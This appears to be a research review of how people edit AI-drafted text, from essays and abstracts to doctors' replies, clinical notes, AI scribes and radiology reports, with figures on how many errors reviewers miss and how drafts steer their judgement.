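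Da Silva and colleagues also scored the abstracts with software before and after editing. Before editing, the AI abstracts were clearer about who did what and had better sentence structure, but they scored worse on coherence, which depends on how well a text connects its sentences and introduces new information. All of these differences remained after an average of about 300 edit actions per session, so people had edited the AI's sentences without fixing the weaker coherence of the abstract as a whole.

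These scores measure style, not whether authors corrected mistakes about the research. But incoherence is hard to fix one phrase at a time. An official has a similar problem when a draft summary treats two conflicting dates as separate facts, because each sentence may look fine on its own.

### Drafts made from the writer's own ideas

Gero, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Planning to Revision*, tested AI help at different stages of writing with 253 people, who each wrote a short argumentative essay. Those who had help with drafting wrote their own outline, then edited the essay an AI produced from it. All kinds of help reduced people's sense that the essay was theirs, planning help the least and drafting help the most.

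*Write the bad first draft yourself*, an online lesson on using AI at work, gives more detailed figures from the experiment. People who edited an AI draft credited the AI with 56.9% of the text and 26.9% of the ideas, even though the outline was their own. They changed the draft more than other participants changed their own prose, but about nine in ten of the AI's five-word sequences stayed in.

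A five-word run is any five consecutive words, so a 250-word essay contains 246 overlapping runs. Replacing one word in the middle of a sentence breaks five of them, so five replacements spread across the essay would break 25 and leave about nine in ten intact. People may have made more than five changes, since edits close together break fewer runs than edits spread apart, but most of the draft stayed as the AI wrote it.

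The 26.9% is harder to interpret. An outline leaves out examples, reasons and links between points, so the AI had to supply some ideas to fill 200 to 300 words. People may also have credited the AI with ideas because they didn't recognise the wording. In either case, someone who supplies the outline can still approve claims she didn't think of.

The order of work seems to affect how much ownership people feel over the result. The same lesson describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which 269 professionals did short writing tasks from their own occupations. Those who copied the AI's text felt much less ownership than those who worked without AI. Those who wrote a draft first and then used AI to refine it felt about as much ownership as those who worked without AI. Neither experiment tested knowledge of a source, which is different from a feeling of ownership.

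### Editing a draft into your own voice

Essay writers may have had little reason to replace good sentences. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) gave people a reason by choosing tasks where personal style matters, such as wedding vows, eulogies and apologies. Each participant planned the details for six texts. They wrote some of the texts themselves. For the others, they started with an AI draft that used their details and edited it until it sounded like them. The analysis covers 81 people.

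Baumler and colleagues measured style with a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts by the same author. Editing moved the drafts towards the participants' own style by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.55) and away from the AI's style by slightly less (g = −0.41). But the edited texts were still much closer to AI writing than to what the same people wrote unaided (g = −1.43). They also resembled other participants' edited texts more than their own editor's unaided writing.

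Participants didn't seem to notice. They rated the edited texts and the ones they had written alone as equally representative of their style (g = 0.01, p = 0.91). Afterwards, 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit AI drafts for this sort of writing.

Participants may have been right by their own standards. The model picks up statistical habits that a writer may not care about, and its scores correlated only weakly with participants' ratings (r = 0.24). It also compared texts from different tasks, such as an edited apology and unaided vows, so some differences may come from the task. Baumler and colleagues accept that their measure may underestimate how well people captured their own style. But the remaining gap is large enough that editors probably kept more of the AI's habits than they realised.

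### The draft as a reference point

Fourie offers a theory of why people stop early. An author who isn't sure how good an argument is can compare it with the draft in front of her, which is easier than judging it on its own. But the comparison may give alternatives extra credit for resembling the draft. In simplified form:

*perceived quality = true quality + weight × similarity to the draft + random error*

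Suppose, with invented numbers, that a historian has two explanations of an event. The familiar one deserves 6 out of 10 and matches the AI draft completely, so its similarity is 1. The rival deserves 7 but has a similarity of only 0.2. If similarity has a weight of 2 and we ignore random error, she rates the familiar explanation 8 and the rival 7.4, so she keeps the worse one. She would choose the rival only if the weight were below 1.25.

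Writing more versions may not help a reviewer who favours text that resembles the AI draft. Random errors of judgement do little harm when she has more versions to choose from, because better ones still tend to win. But a preference for similarity biases every comparison toward the draft, so extra versions can give her more near-copies of it to prefer.

According to the economic theory that Fourie adapts, the weight should be greater when the author is more uncertain. Fourie conjectures that it is also greater when the author's judgement is weaker. The theory also allows for a benefit, since a reference point can make people more accurate about options close to it.

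The draft also acts as a default. Fourie cites a review of 58 studies in which defaults shifted choices by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Defaults have less influence on people with strong preferences, so an author who already knows what she wants to argue should be harder to sway. Stopping early can be reasonable if the draft is already good, since another hour of work may not improve it enough to be worth the time. But Fourie predicts that authors will stop sooner than they would endorse on reflection, because the effort comes now and the benefit later.

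He acknowledges that none of this has been tested on scholars, and that no available evidence isolates a bonus for similarity. The closest experiment he cites is by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, who gave 2,582 people a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of a public question. Their opinions moved towards that side by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, more than when people read the same arguments as fixed text. Most thought the suggestions were balanced, and warnings made no measurable difference. Williams-Ceci and colleagues explain the shift differently, attributing it to having written in support of a position.

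### Whether good drafts simply need fewer changes

A simpler explanation is that people keep most of a draft because most of it is good. In Gero and colleagues' experiment, the essays edited from AI drafts scored highest. Hazra and colleagues found that authors edited readable abstracts more lightly, whether a person or an AI had written them. Da Silva and colleagues found that the weakest passages improved most, and that a passage's score before editing predicted the change far better than its origin did.

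Regression to the mean could explain much of that last result, which makes it less convincing. The same effect probably explains much of what Etkin and colleagues found when they compared stronger and weaker readers, and it could also explain why edits to the best passages usually lowered their scores.

What people believe about a draft affects how much they change it. People who knew that humans had written their abstracts changed 248 characters on average, while those who didn't know changed 310 (p = 0.045). Both groups had the same abstracts, so quality can't explain this difference either.

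The 2022 summaries show that people also keep too much of mediocre drafts. Lai and colleagues' writers could produce better Reddit summaries from scratch than they did by editing, whether the draft came from an AI or a person, so the problem does not seem specific to AI drafts. Baumler and colleagues' results fit either explanation, since their participants kept much of the AI's style but were satisfied with the outcome.

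Factual errors are harder for editors to correct than problems of style. Participants in Baumler and colleagues' study reported correcting facts in about 31% of the texts they edited, but they could do this from memory because they had made up the details themselves. A physician correcting an AI-drafted reply to a patient may first have to find the relevant fact in the medical record.

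## Doctors correcting AI-drafted messages and notes

Many patients can now write to their doctor through an online portal, and answering them takes up a growing part of the doctor's working day. By 2025, more than 100 health systems were using AI to help with these inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. When the AI drafts a reply, the doctor reads the patient's message, corrects the draft and sends it under her own name. The sources for her reply are the message and the patient's medical record.

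### Four faulty replies out of eighteen

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors do this job in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington worked through a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply, which they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained planted errors:

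- a misspelt drug name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

The 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of them failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors. Only one physician corrected all four.

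Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each draft without fixing the error. Someone who saw only a log of their edits would have thought these physicians were reviewing carefully.

Five of the 20 physicians caught the error in the ketoacidosis case, where the message described textbook signs of the condition and the draft offered general advice about stomach viruses. In diabetic ketoacidosis, a lack of insulin makes the body burn fat so fast that acids build up in the blood, which can be fatal without urgent treatment. A child who has it may vomit and complain of stomach pain, as with a virus, but is typically also very thirsty, urinates a lot and breathes fast. To catch the error, a physician had to read the message closely enough to notice the signs, think of diabetes, and realise that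 the child needed emergency care. Checking the draft sentence by sentence would not have helped much, because the advice was reasonable for a child with a virus.

Medical Economics reports that 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% believed they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

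The study had no group of physicians who wrote their replies from scratch. Some of the 15 who missed the ketoacidosis might have missed it without a draft too, and doctors can also misspell drug names or give outdated advice when they write their own replies. For the escaped-error formula, the study measured the share of errors that reviewers miss, but not how many errors they would have made themselves. The setting was also artificial, since no real patient was at risk and, in practice, a family doctor might know the child.

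An earlier experiment did include replies written without AI drafts. Chen and colleagues (2024) had six cancer doctors answer questions from invented patients, then edit GPT-4's answers to the same questions. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where several of the researchers worked, reports that the edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the doctors' own replies. About 7% of the drafts could have put a patient at risk if left unedited, most often because they didn't tell the patient to seek care immediately. Biro and colleagues planted the same fault in their blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts, so they were testing a kind of error that AI systems have also made on their own.

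### How much of a reply a doctor would change

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much AI replies differ from what clinicians would write. They collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians at a rural US hospital system. They trained models on 144,000 of these and built three test sets, totaling 700 messages, from the rest.

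Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how much editing AI drafts would need, without having clinicians edit any. A language model compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written without seeing the draft, and estimated how much she would have to delete and add to turn the draft into her own reply. One of the best systems was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions on what a good reply covers. Of the content in its drafts, 20% matched the clinician's reply, and the drafts contained 43% of what she wanted to say. A doctor who insisted on her own reply would therefore have deleted four-fifths of the draft and written more than half of her message herself. The researchers combine the two figures into a single score and conclude that the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26%.

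Even another clinician's reply would have reduced editing by only 24%. Doctors answer the same message in different ways, so a low score doesn't mean that a draft is bad.

The differences in content are more worrying. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, whereas models without special training or instructions did so in 2%. These models gave a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians, and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 19%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and had constant nausea. The AI's reply suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medicine, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

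The AI's reply leaves out a question but may contain no false statements, so a doctor who checks only whether the draft is reasonable may approve it. Better training can reduce the problem. Seegmiller and colleagues trained models to cover what clinicians usually cover, and those models asked about symptoms in 29% of replies.

The estimate assumes a doctor who edits until the draft matches what she would have written. The doctors in Chen and colleagues' study stopped well before that point, as did the essay writers and abstract editors in the experiments on general writing. Real doctors probably edit less than the estimate implies and send patients more of the AI's content.

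Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the research, told Dartmouth that changing 75% of a drafted message might take him more time and energy than writing it from scratch. He guessed that drafts help substantially only when the doctor changes less than 30%.

In real-world pilots, few clinicians used AI-drafted replies to patients, nearly all the drafts needed editing, and the time savings were inconsistent, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies published between 2023 and 2025. Researchers at New York University found that the drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, or 7%, though reviewing and editing them might offset that saving, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Doctors who write most of their own replies have fewer chances to send a faulty draft than the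 physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation, who had a draft for every message. That protection will shrink as the drafts improve and doctors use more of them.

### Editing hospital notes

The best evidence in favour of editing comes from hospital paperwork. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) report a small randomised trial in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital. They assigned 21 doctors either to edit AI drafts or to write without AI. Four dropped out for lack of time before learning their group, leaving eight editors and nine writers.

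Everyone worked from the same six invented patient records. For each patient they produced a discharge summary, which describes the hospital stay, and then a referral letter. The AI tool put facts from the record into a template. The writers had the same template and could copy and paste from the record.

On average, editors finished the summaries 59 seconds faster than the writers (95% confidence interval: 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower) and the referral letters 53 seconds slower (7 seconds faster to 113 seconds slower). Neither difference was statistically significant, but both could be sizeable, since the writers took about seven and a half minutes per summary and less than three minutes per letter.

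Eye specialists then rated the documents from 0 to 10 without knowing who or what had produced them. The average scores, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| | Unedited AI draft | Written by a doctor | AI draft edited by a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 (5.5–6.5) | 6.9 (6.3–7.6) | 7.8 (7.4–8.2) |
| Referral letter | 5.3 (4.9–5.8) | 6.8 (6.2–7.4) | 8.0 (7.6–8.4) |

After the analysis accounted for each doctor having produced several documents, editing had a significant advantage over writing for letters (1.17 points, interval 0.41 to 1.93) but not for summaries (0.84 points, interval −0.24 to 1.91).

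The AI drafts were worse than what the doctors wrote by hand, but the edited versions were better than either, so the editors can't have been approving drafts without reading them. Takayama and colleagues suggest that the AI spares doctors the work of finding and arranging facts, which leaves them more attention for judging the content.

The scores warrant some caution. A single specialist rated all the documents for each case, and two of the five raters had also written the patient records. The raters could often guess how a document had been written, correctly identifying 76% of the handwritten summaries and 60% of the edited ones. The trial also didn't test what the doctors knew about the patients afterwards.

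The timing results may hint at that. Takayama and colleagues think editing the letters was slow because doctors have their own ways of writing them and a rigid template gets in the way. But every doctor wrote the letter straight after the summary for the same patient, so those who had written the summary by hand had already worked through the record and may have needed to look up less for the letter. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

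*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at individual errors. Six emergency doctors in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After a one-hour break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order. The researchers had trained the AI system on notes from the doctors' hospital. The median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds.

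Three other doctors, who didn't know which notes were which, scored them from 1 to 5. They rated the edited notes slightly above the handwritten ones on completeness, correctness, conciseness and usefulness. But the unedited drafts scored slightly higher than the edited notes on completeness (4.34 vs 4.23) and correctness (4.45 vs 4.38). The doctors who edited the drafts had shortened them, and seem to have cut some useful material.

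The edited notes also stayed close to the drafts. On a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, they scored 0.83 against the AI draft and 0.69 against the note the same doctor had written by hand for the same patient. For one of the six doctors, the edited notes were about as close to the handwritten ones as to the drafts.

Song and colleagues checked the 50 drafts for errors and found one false statement and six omissions. The false statement described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. That is a much better result than in Biro and colleagues' simulation, but it is based on a single error.

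The splint was easier to catch than the child's ketoacidosis for two reasons. The draft stated outright that there was a splint, so a doctor only had to ask whether that was true. The doctors had also written up the same patient by hand at least an hour earlier, so they already had their own account of the case. Doctors using such a tool on a normal shift would not have written the note first.

The omissions are harder to interpret. Song and colleagues compared the six drafts that had left something out with the 36 notes doctors had written by hand for those patients. Of the 36 notes, 21 left out the same item, so Song and colleagues conclude that the missing items were probably unimportant. Doctors leave things out too, so AI shouldn't be blamed for every gap. But the other 15 notes included the item, so in about four cases out of ten, a doctor who thought it worth recording got a draft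 without it. Song and colleagues didn't check the edited notes for the omissions, so the results don't show how often doctors put the missing item back.

Doctors may check less in everyday work than in an experiment. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI for documentation at least once a week. These users estimated that they checked 70% of the AI's outputs line by line, and those who trusted AI more tended to check less. Almost two-thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient. People probably overstate their diligence in surveys, so the true share checked may be lower.

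### When the doctor has met the patient

A doctor who has examined the patient can check a note against her own memory as well as the record. As evidence that human review works, *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes produced by speech-recognition software.

The figure is the share of notes with at least one such error, and comes from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. They followed 217 notes dictated by doctors at two US health systems. Software turned the recordings into text, professional transcriptionists corrected the text, and the doctors then reviewed and signed it. At least one significant error was present in 138 notes after the software transcribed them,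 32 after the transcriptionists corrected them, and 17 after the doctors signed them.

The transcriptionists therefore account for 106 of the 121 notes that people fixed. Correcting transcripts was their whole job, and they had the recording. The doctors fixed fewer, but they still roughly halved the number of faulty notes that reached them. They had an advantage over the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation because they had dictated the notes themselves. A doctor who dictated "Rapamune", a drug for transplant patients, has a good chance of noticing "Verapamil", a heart drug, in its place.

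Dictation also makes omissions easier to catch, because every word the doctor speaks belongs in the note. Even so, reviewers seem to have caught missing words slightly less often than other errors. Missing words made up 35% of all errors in the software's text, 38% after the transcriptionists' edits and 41% in the signed notes. In one case, a doctor prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", which left a sentence that still read like a normal prescription, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put the words back.

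The best evidence that AI text need not steer doctors comes from a large trial in which they met the patient right after reading it. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of them talked to a chatbot for about three and a half minutes before seeing a specialist. The chatbot then wrote a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialists read in an average of 15 seconds. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot on their own and 4.4 minutes for those who had not.

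Tao and colleagues tested whether the reports had influenced the specialists by training a program to identify which notes came from consultations with a report and which came from those without. The program did no better than chance (p = 0.81). They also found no significant difference in how many diagnoses, tests and treatments the specialists recorded.

This is weaker evidence of independence than it appears. Roughly a quarter to a third of the notes were blank in the sections that Tao and colleagues compared with the chatbot's reports, so those notes can't show whether the chatbot influenced the specialist. The number of diagnoses also stays the same when a specialist replaces one diagnosis with another. When the chatbot was right, a specialist who copied its conclusion would have written the same thing as one who reached it alone.

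But the trial's design does suggest how to limit a draft's influence. The researchers had the specialists view the report on the patient's phone so that nobody could paste it into the notes. The specialists then questioned the patient and wrote their own notes, with the AI's text as one piece of information among several. The trial is not evidence that doctors can safely edit AI drafts, because none of the specialists edited one.

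### AI scribes and what doctors remember

AI scribes combine features of all these systems. A scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. As with dictation, the doctor was in the room, but the software selects what to include. O'Kane and colleagues describe this as a shift from author to editor.

Doctors have taken up AI scribes unevenly. In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, 238 physicians had one of two commercial scribes or worked as usual. Those with a scribe used it in about a third of visits, and roughly 15% never used it, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). O'Kane and colleagues report that only one of the two products reduced the time doctors spent on notes compared with usual care. They also found that studies whose researchers had financial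 ties to a product reported time savings more consistently than studies without them.

The scribes' errors are mostly omissions. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes were unsupported by the conversation, while 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained relevant information that the notes left out. The researchers classed 44% of the unsupported sentences and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Because a transcript is much longer than a note, these percentages understate the difference. For a 300-sentence consultation and a 40-sentence note, those rates would produce an average of 0.6 unsupported sentences, about 0.3 of them major, and 10 omissions, nearly 2 of them major.

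Doctors' own notes have gaps too. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which nurses did not record about half of the problems they discussed with patients, and a comparison in which AI omitted less than clinicians. An AI scribe could therefore produce a more complete record than the doctor would, even if the doctor never added what it left out.

To correct an AI scribe's notes, a doctor has to remember what the patient said. In interviews for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, physicians reported that they relied on memory to make these corrections, and several felt that using the scribe had made their memory of patients worse. One used to recall a whole visit within 15 seconds of opening a note from the previous month, but the scribe's notes didn't bring visits back this way. The physician wondered whether taking notes had fixed the visits in memory. *The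 Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England, reports that a few clinicians similarly found that the AI's summaries didn't bring a consultation back to them as their own notes did.

These impressions come from a small number of people and have two possible causes. Doctors may remember less of a visit when they don't write the note, as the generation effect would predict. Or they may remember just as much but find someone else's wording a poor reminder. An experiment could distinguish between these by asking doctors about a patient before showing them the note, and again afterwards. It might also show that using a scribe helps doctors remember the visit, since those who use one often report that they can give the patient their full attention, and people tend to remember what they attend to.

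Searches of medical and computer-science archives found no experiment testing what doctors remember of a patient after approving an AI-drafted note. Researchers have measured how long doctors take to edit AI notes, how good the notes are and how exhausted the doctors feel.

The gap matters more for scribes than for most drafting tools, because the source may be deleted. O'Kane and colleagues note that products differ in how long they keep recordings and transcripts, and that automatic deletion, which protects patients' privacy, is preferable where appropriate. Once these are gone, the doctor can check the note only against her memory. In Zhou and colleagues' study, half of the dictated notes waited more than 23 hours for the doctor's signature.

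## Radiologists editing AI-drafted reports with the image in view

A radiologist correcting an AI-drafted report can check it against the X-ray or scan, which stays on her screen as she works, while a doctor correcting an AI scribe's note may have only her memory to check it against. If access to the source were enough, AI drafts would do little harm in radiology.

### Faster reports and fewer nodules

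Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Using a Generative AI Model in Chest Radiography Reporting*, had five radiologists report on 758 chest X-rays without help, then again with drafts from an AI system called AIRead. Average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. On a subset of 258 images, the researchers also measured sensitivity, the share of real abnormalities that the radiologists reported. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* gives these results:

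| Finding | Sensitivity without draft | Sensitivity with draft |
|---|---|---|
| Widening of the middle of the chest | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| Lesions of the lung's lining | 77.7% | 87.4% |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) | 56.8% | 74.7% |
| Lung opacity | 28.8% | 51.3% |
| Nodules | 86.7% | 80.0% |

With AI drafts, the radiologists caught more of almost every type of finding, but they missed three nodules in 15, up from two without the drafts. A nodule is a small round spot that may be an early cancer. In one X-ray, three of the five radiologists reported a nodule when working alone. The AI draft for that image described "granulomatous calcifications", small hardened scars usually left by old infections. With the draft, four radiologists reported calcifications and only one still reported the nodule.

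This change of wording may explain the fall in sensitivity, according to *Enhancing Radiology Efficiency with Generative AI in Chest Radiography*, a summary of the experiment. If the scoring counts only reports that mention a nodule, a radiologist who sees the spot but calls it a calcification is scored as missing it, so the fall could come partly from the scoring. But the wording matters to the doctor who receives the report, because she might order another scan for a possible nodule and do nothing about a calcification. If the draft was right, it spared some patients a scan, but if it was wrong, radiologists dismissed a spot they would otherwise have flagged, even with the image in view.

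The drafts also made the radiologists' performance more alike. Individual sensitivities ranged from 54.2% to 80.7% without drafts and from 71.1% to 80.8% with them, so the weakest readers gained most and the top score hardly changed. Specificity, the share of normal findings that a reader correctly calls normal, ranged from 84.9% to 93.4% without drafts and from 85.2% to 87.3% with them. The most specific reader's false-alarm rate therefore rose from 6.6% to at least 12.7%. Hospitals ask for second opinions because two radiologists tend to make different mistakes, so a second opinion is probably less useful if both edit the same draft.

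The time saving may be smaller than it looks. All five readers read the images without help first, so some familiarity could have carried over. One of them took longer with the drafts. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* points out that the study's corresponding author worked for the AI's developer.

### Approving more drafts unchanged

In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, Hong and colleagues then tracked five radiologists as they got used to drafts while working through 756 chest X-rays in seven batches. The share of drafts the radiologists approved without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, and their average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds.

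A radiologist who learns that the drafts are usually right might approve more of them and work faster. This could be because she stops rewording sentences that were already correct, which does no harm, or because she also stops searching the corners of the image and misses more. Approval rates and reading times would look the same in both cases. Some of the extra speed could also come from ordinary practice, which she would have gained without AI.

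Some evidence supports trusting the drafts. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), three chest specialists rated reports on 478 emergency patients and judged 84.5% of AIRead's reports acceptable, compared with 74.3% of those that radiologists had written. A radiologist who rewrites half of such drafts may be wasting time. The follow-up, however, used a research model called KARA-CXR, and radiologists approved 68.9% of its drafts unchanged for normal X-rays but 52.6% for the more difficult abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*.

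Hong and colleagues write that radiologists' growing comfort with the drafts "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy of the final reports". They call for research on whether long exposure to drafts changes what radiologists will accept. Researchers could test this by planting the same kinds of error in the first and last batches of drafts and comparing how many the radiologists catch.

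### A pilot with planted errors

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, planted errors in some of the drafts but didn't compare early and late batches. They gave one qualified radiologist and two trainees 20 chest CT scans. Each reader reported half of the scans from a standard template and half from a draft. GPT-4 wrote the drafts using the findings in the scans' original reports. For half the scans, the researchers had it introduce one to three errors, such as an invented or missing finding.

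The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with templates to 435 seconds with AI drafts (p = 0.003). A separate radiologist checked the signed reports and found an average of 0.38 clinically significant errors with templates and 0.27 with drafts, a difference that was not statistically significant.

These averages amount to about eight errors in 30 reports with drafts and 11 in 29 with templates. If the reports were independent, the true error rate with drafts could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% lower to 75% higher than with templates. The real uncertainty is greater because the same three people wrote all the reports, and they responded very differently to the drafts. One reader's average time fell from 717 to 398 seconds, while another's rose from 947 to 1,015. If one in five radiologists becomes careless with drafts, about half of all groups of three would include no such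 radiologist.

Half the drafts had no planted errors and repeated findings from real radiologists' reports, so they should have helped, and that could also have offset harm from the faulty half. Acosta and colleagues compared each half with the templates and found no significant differences, but each comparison used only about 15 drafted reports. They published the total number of errors in the signed reports but not how many planted errors remained, so their results don't show what share of errors reviewers miss.

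The template is also a kind of draft. It describes a normal chest, with lines such as "No pleural effusion", and the radiologist changes whatever is wrong. A radiologist who overlooks an abnormality leaves the normal line in place and signs a false statement, with or without AI. The pilot compares two kinds of prewritten text. This matches the way many radiologists work, but it may hide a disadvantage that both kinds have compared with a blank page.

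### Drafts in working hospitals

The largest test in daily practice comes from Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals around Chicago. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using AI drafts to an equal number they had reported before getting the tool. Average time per report fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, a drop of 15.5%. Radiologists without the drafts showed no such change over the same period.

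The radiologists edited the AI drafts before signing them. Huang and colleagues counted the words they added, deleted or replaced and divided the total by the length of the draft. The median was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for other body parts, so a 100-word draft on a knee might need 63 word changes.

Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or in how often the reports omitted something. Radiologists added corrections to 16 of the reports they signed before they had the tool and 17 of those they signed with it. The corrections are weak evidence because they depend on somebody noticing a mistake, and at about one report in 700, they must miss most errors. The blind review is much better evidence, although the reviewers gave unanimous scores to only 61% of reports. Huang and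 colleagues did not randomise who used the drafts or when. The radiologists could also choose whether to use each draft, so they may have set aside the worst ones.

A smaller study in three Chinese hospitals also favours editing. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, had two junior radiologists report on each of 296 patients, one with an AI draft and one without. Those with drafts were 18.3% faster, and experts rated their reports higher (4.36 vs 4.12 out of 5). A senior radiologist corrected every report before it reached a doctor, so the juniors were not the final check.

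An AI draft can contain errors and still be as good as a person's first attempt. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026) describes a large chest X-ray study in which raters identified missed findings in 18.5% of their assessments of AI reports and 17.8% of those of radiologists' reports.

Even so, some omissions in drafts are serious. Huang and colleagues used their AI's drafts to screen 97,651 X-rays for unexpected cases of pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. Radiologists had reported 33 cases urgent enough to call the patient's doctors. The AI flagged 24 of them and drafted reports of no significant pneumothorax for the other nine, eight of which were small or uncertain. The count relies on the radiologists' reports, so it leaves out any case that both the AI and the radiologist missed.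 There would be more of these cases if radiologists stopped searching the images.

Developers are now extending AI drafts to more complex scans, such as CT. Northwestern has studied the drafts on 52,230 CT scans, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (2025). In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists estimated that an AI's editable reports cut their time per CT scan from 26 minutes to 13, but the researchers left accuracy and safety for separate evaluation. A CT scan contains hundreds of images, so a hurried reviewer can skip far more than on a single X-ray.

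### Where radiologists look

Eye tracking can show whether radiologists look at the image less when they have a draft. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, tracked eight medical students and trainee radiologists in Aachen. Each read the same 35 chest X-rays three times, at least two weeks apart. On one reading they wrote reports in their own words, on another they filled in a template with a drop-down menu for each finding, and on another they corrected a template that an AI had filled in.

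| | Own words | Empty template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per X-ray | 88 | 37 | 25 |
| Eye movements across the image | 205 | 123 | 97 |
| Agreement with experts (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The readers moved their eyes across the image about half as much with the AI-filled template as when they wrote freely. Most of that drop occurred with the empty template, and the further drop with the AI was not significant. People probably glance back at the image as they compose sentences, and do so less with any form they can fill in quickly.

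Looking less did not make these readers less accurate, because the AI was very good. It scored 0.81 on its own, higher than the readers did with its help, so their changes made its answers worse on average. The readers were clearly not just copying the AI, but more independence would not have made them more accurate.

The danger is in images where the AI finds no abnormality. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, 11 radiologists read 18,680 chest X-rays in their normal work, with AI results visible for two months and hidden for two. Seeing the AI's result cut average reading time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds when the AI had found no abnormality, but didn't change reading time when it had found one. The radiologists therefore saved time on the images where the AI's only possible mistake was a missed abnormality.

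Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested what happens when the AI makes that mistake. In this experiment, mentioned at the start, ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read mammograms from 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with marks from a commercial system. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases and marked something harmless in another 14.

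The median reader found ten of the 14 cancers the AI missed when working without it and five or six when working with it, a fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39%. With the AI, readers' eyes also came to rest on fewer spots in these images, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47. This reduction of about 6% seems too small to explain why they missed so many more cancers. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it. If so, telling people to look harder would only partly solve the problem.

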